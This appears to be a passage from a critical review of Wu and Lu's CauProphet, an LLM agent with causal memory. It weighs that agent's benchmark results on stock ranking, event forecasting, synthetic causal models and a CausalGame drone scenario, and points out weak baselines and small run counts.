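If h is 0 and every weight is 1, three supporting claims and one contradicting claim give a probability of 0.88. The calculation assumes the claims are independent, given whether the relationship holds. Ten supporting claims would give a probability above 0.9999 even if the same confounder explained all ten, as it would if they came from ten years of the caretaker's log.

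In Wu and Lu's largest comparison, agents wrote formulas to rank stocks by their next-day returns. CauProphet's rankings had an average correlation of 0.051 with the true rankings. The same model scored 0.045 with a standard agent program and 0.041 with that program plus a memory of text notes. The 25 percent improvement Wu and Lu report is over the version with text notes, the weakest of the three alternatives. The improvement over the standard program is about 16 percent. The task also doesn't require causal knowledge, because an agent that only predicts prices can do well with correlations that persist.

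On 24 questions about world events, CauProphet's top answer was right 28.6 percent of the time before the outcome was known, compared with 21.3 percent for the standard program. By the day of the outcome, both were right 29.2 percent of the time.

Other tests are closer to causal learning. Wu and Lu generated 800 observations from each of three known causal models and asked CauProphet and the standard program to estimate the effects of interventions. CauProphet got the direction of the effect right in all nine evaluations, while the standard program reversed every direction in the eleven-variable model. This tests knowledge of causes in the world, and CauProphet could use statistical tools, so it did not have to rely on the language model's own judgment.

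The agent's own effects matter most in a drone adventure from *CausalGame*, a benchmark by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) that includes hidden confounders, selection bias and measurement error. The agent has partial information and must choose its own interventions. CauProphet survived longer on average than both standard agent programs in all three scenarios, and won every run in the two that contained traps. It also did better than a version that kept the statistical tools but lacked the causal memory, the working graph and the tool for comparing graphs. Wu and Lu removed all three together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. They also ran each version only three times per scenario. They add that CauProphet relies more on the underlying model's priors when evidence is scarce.
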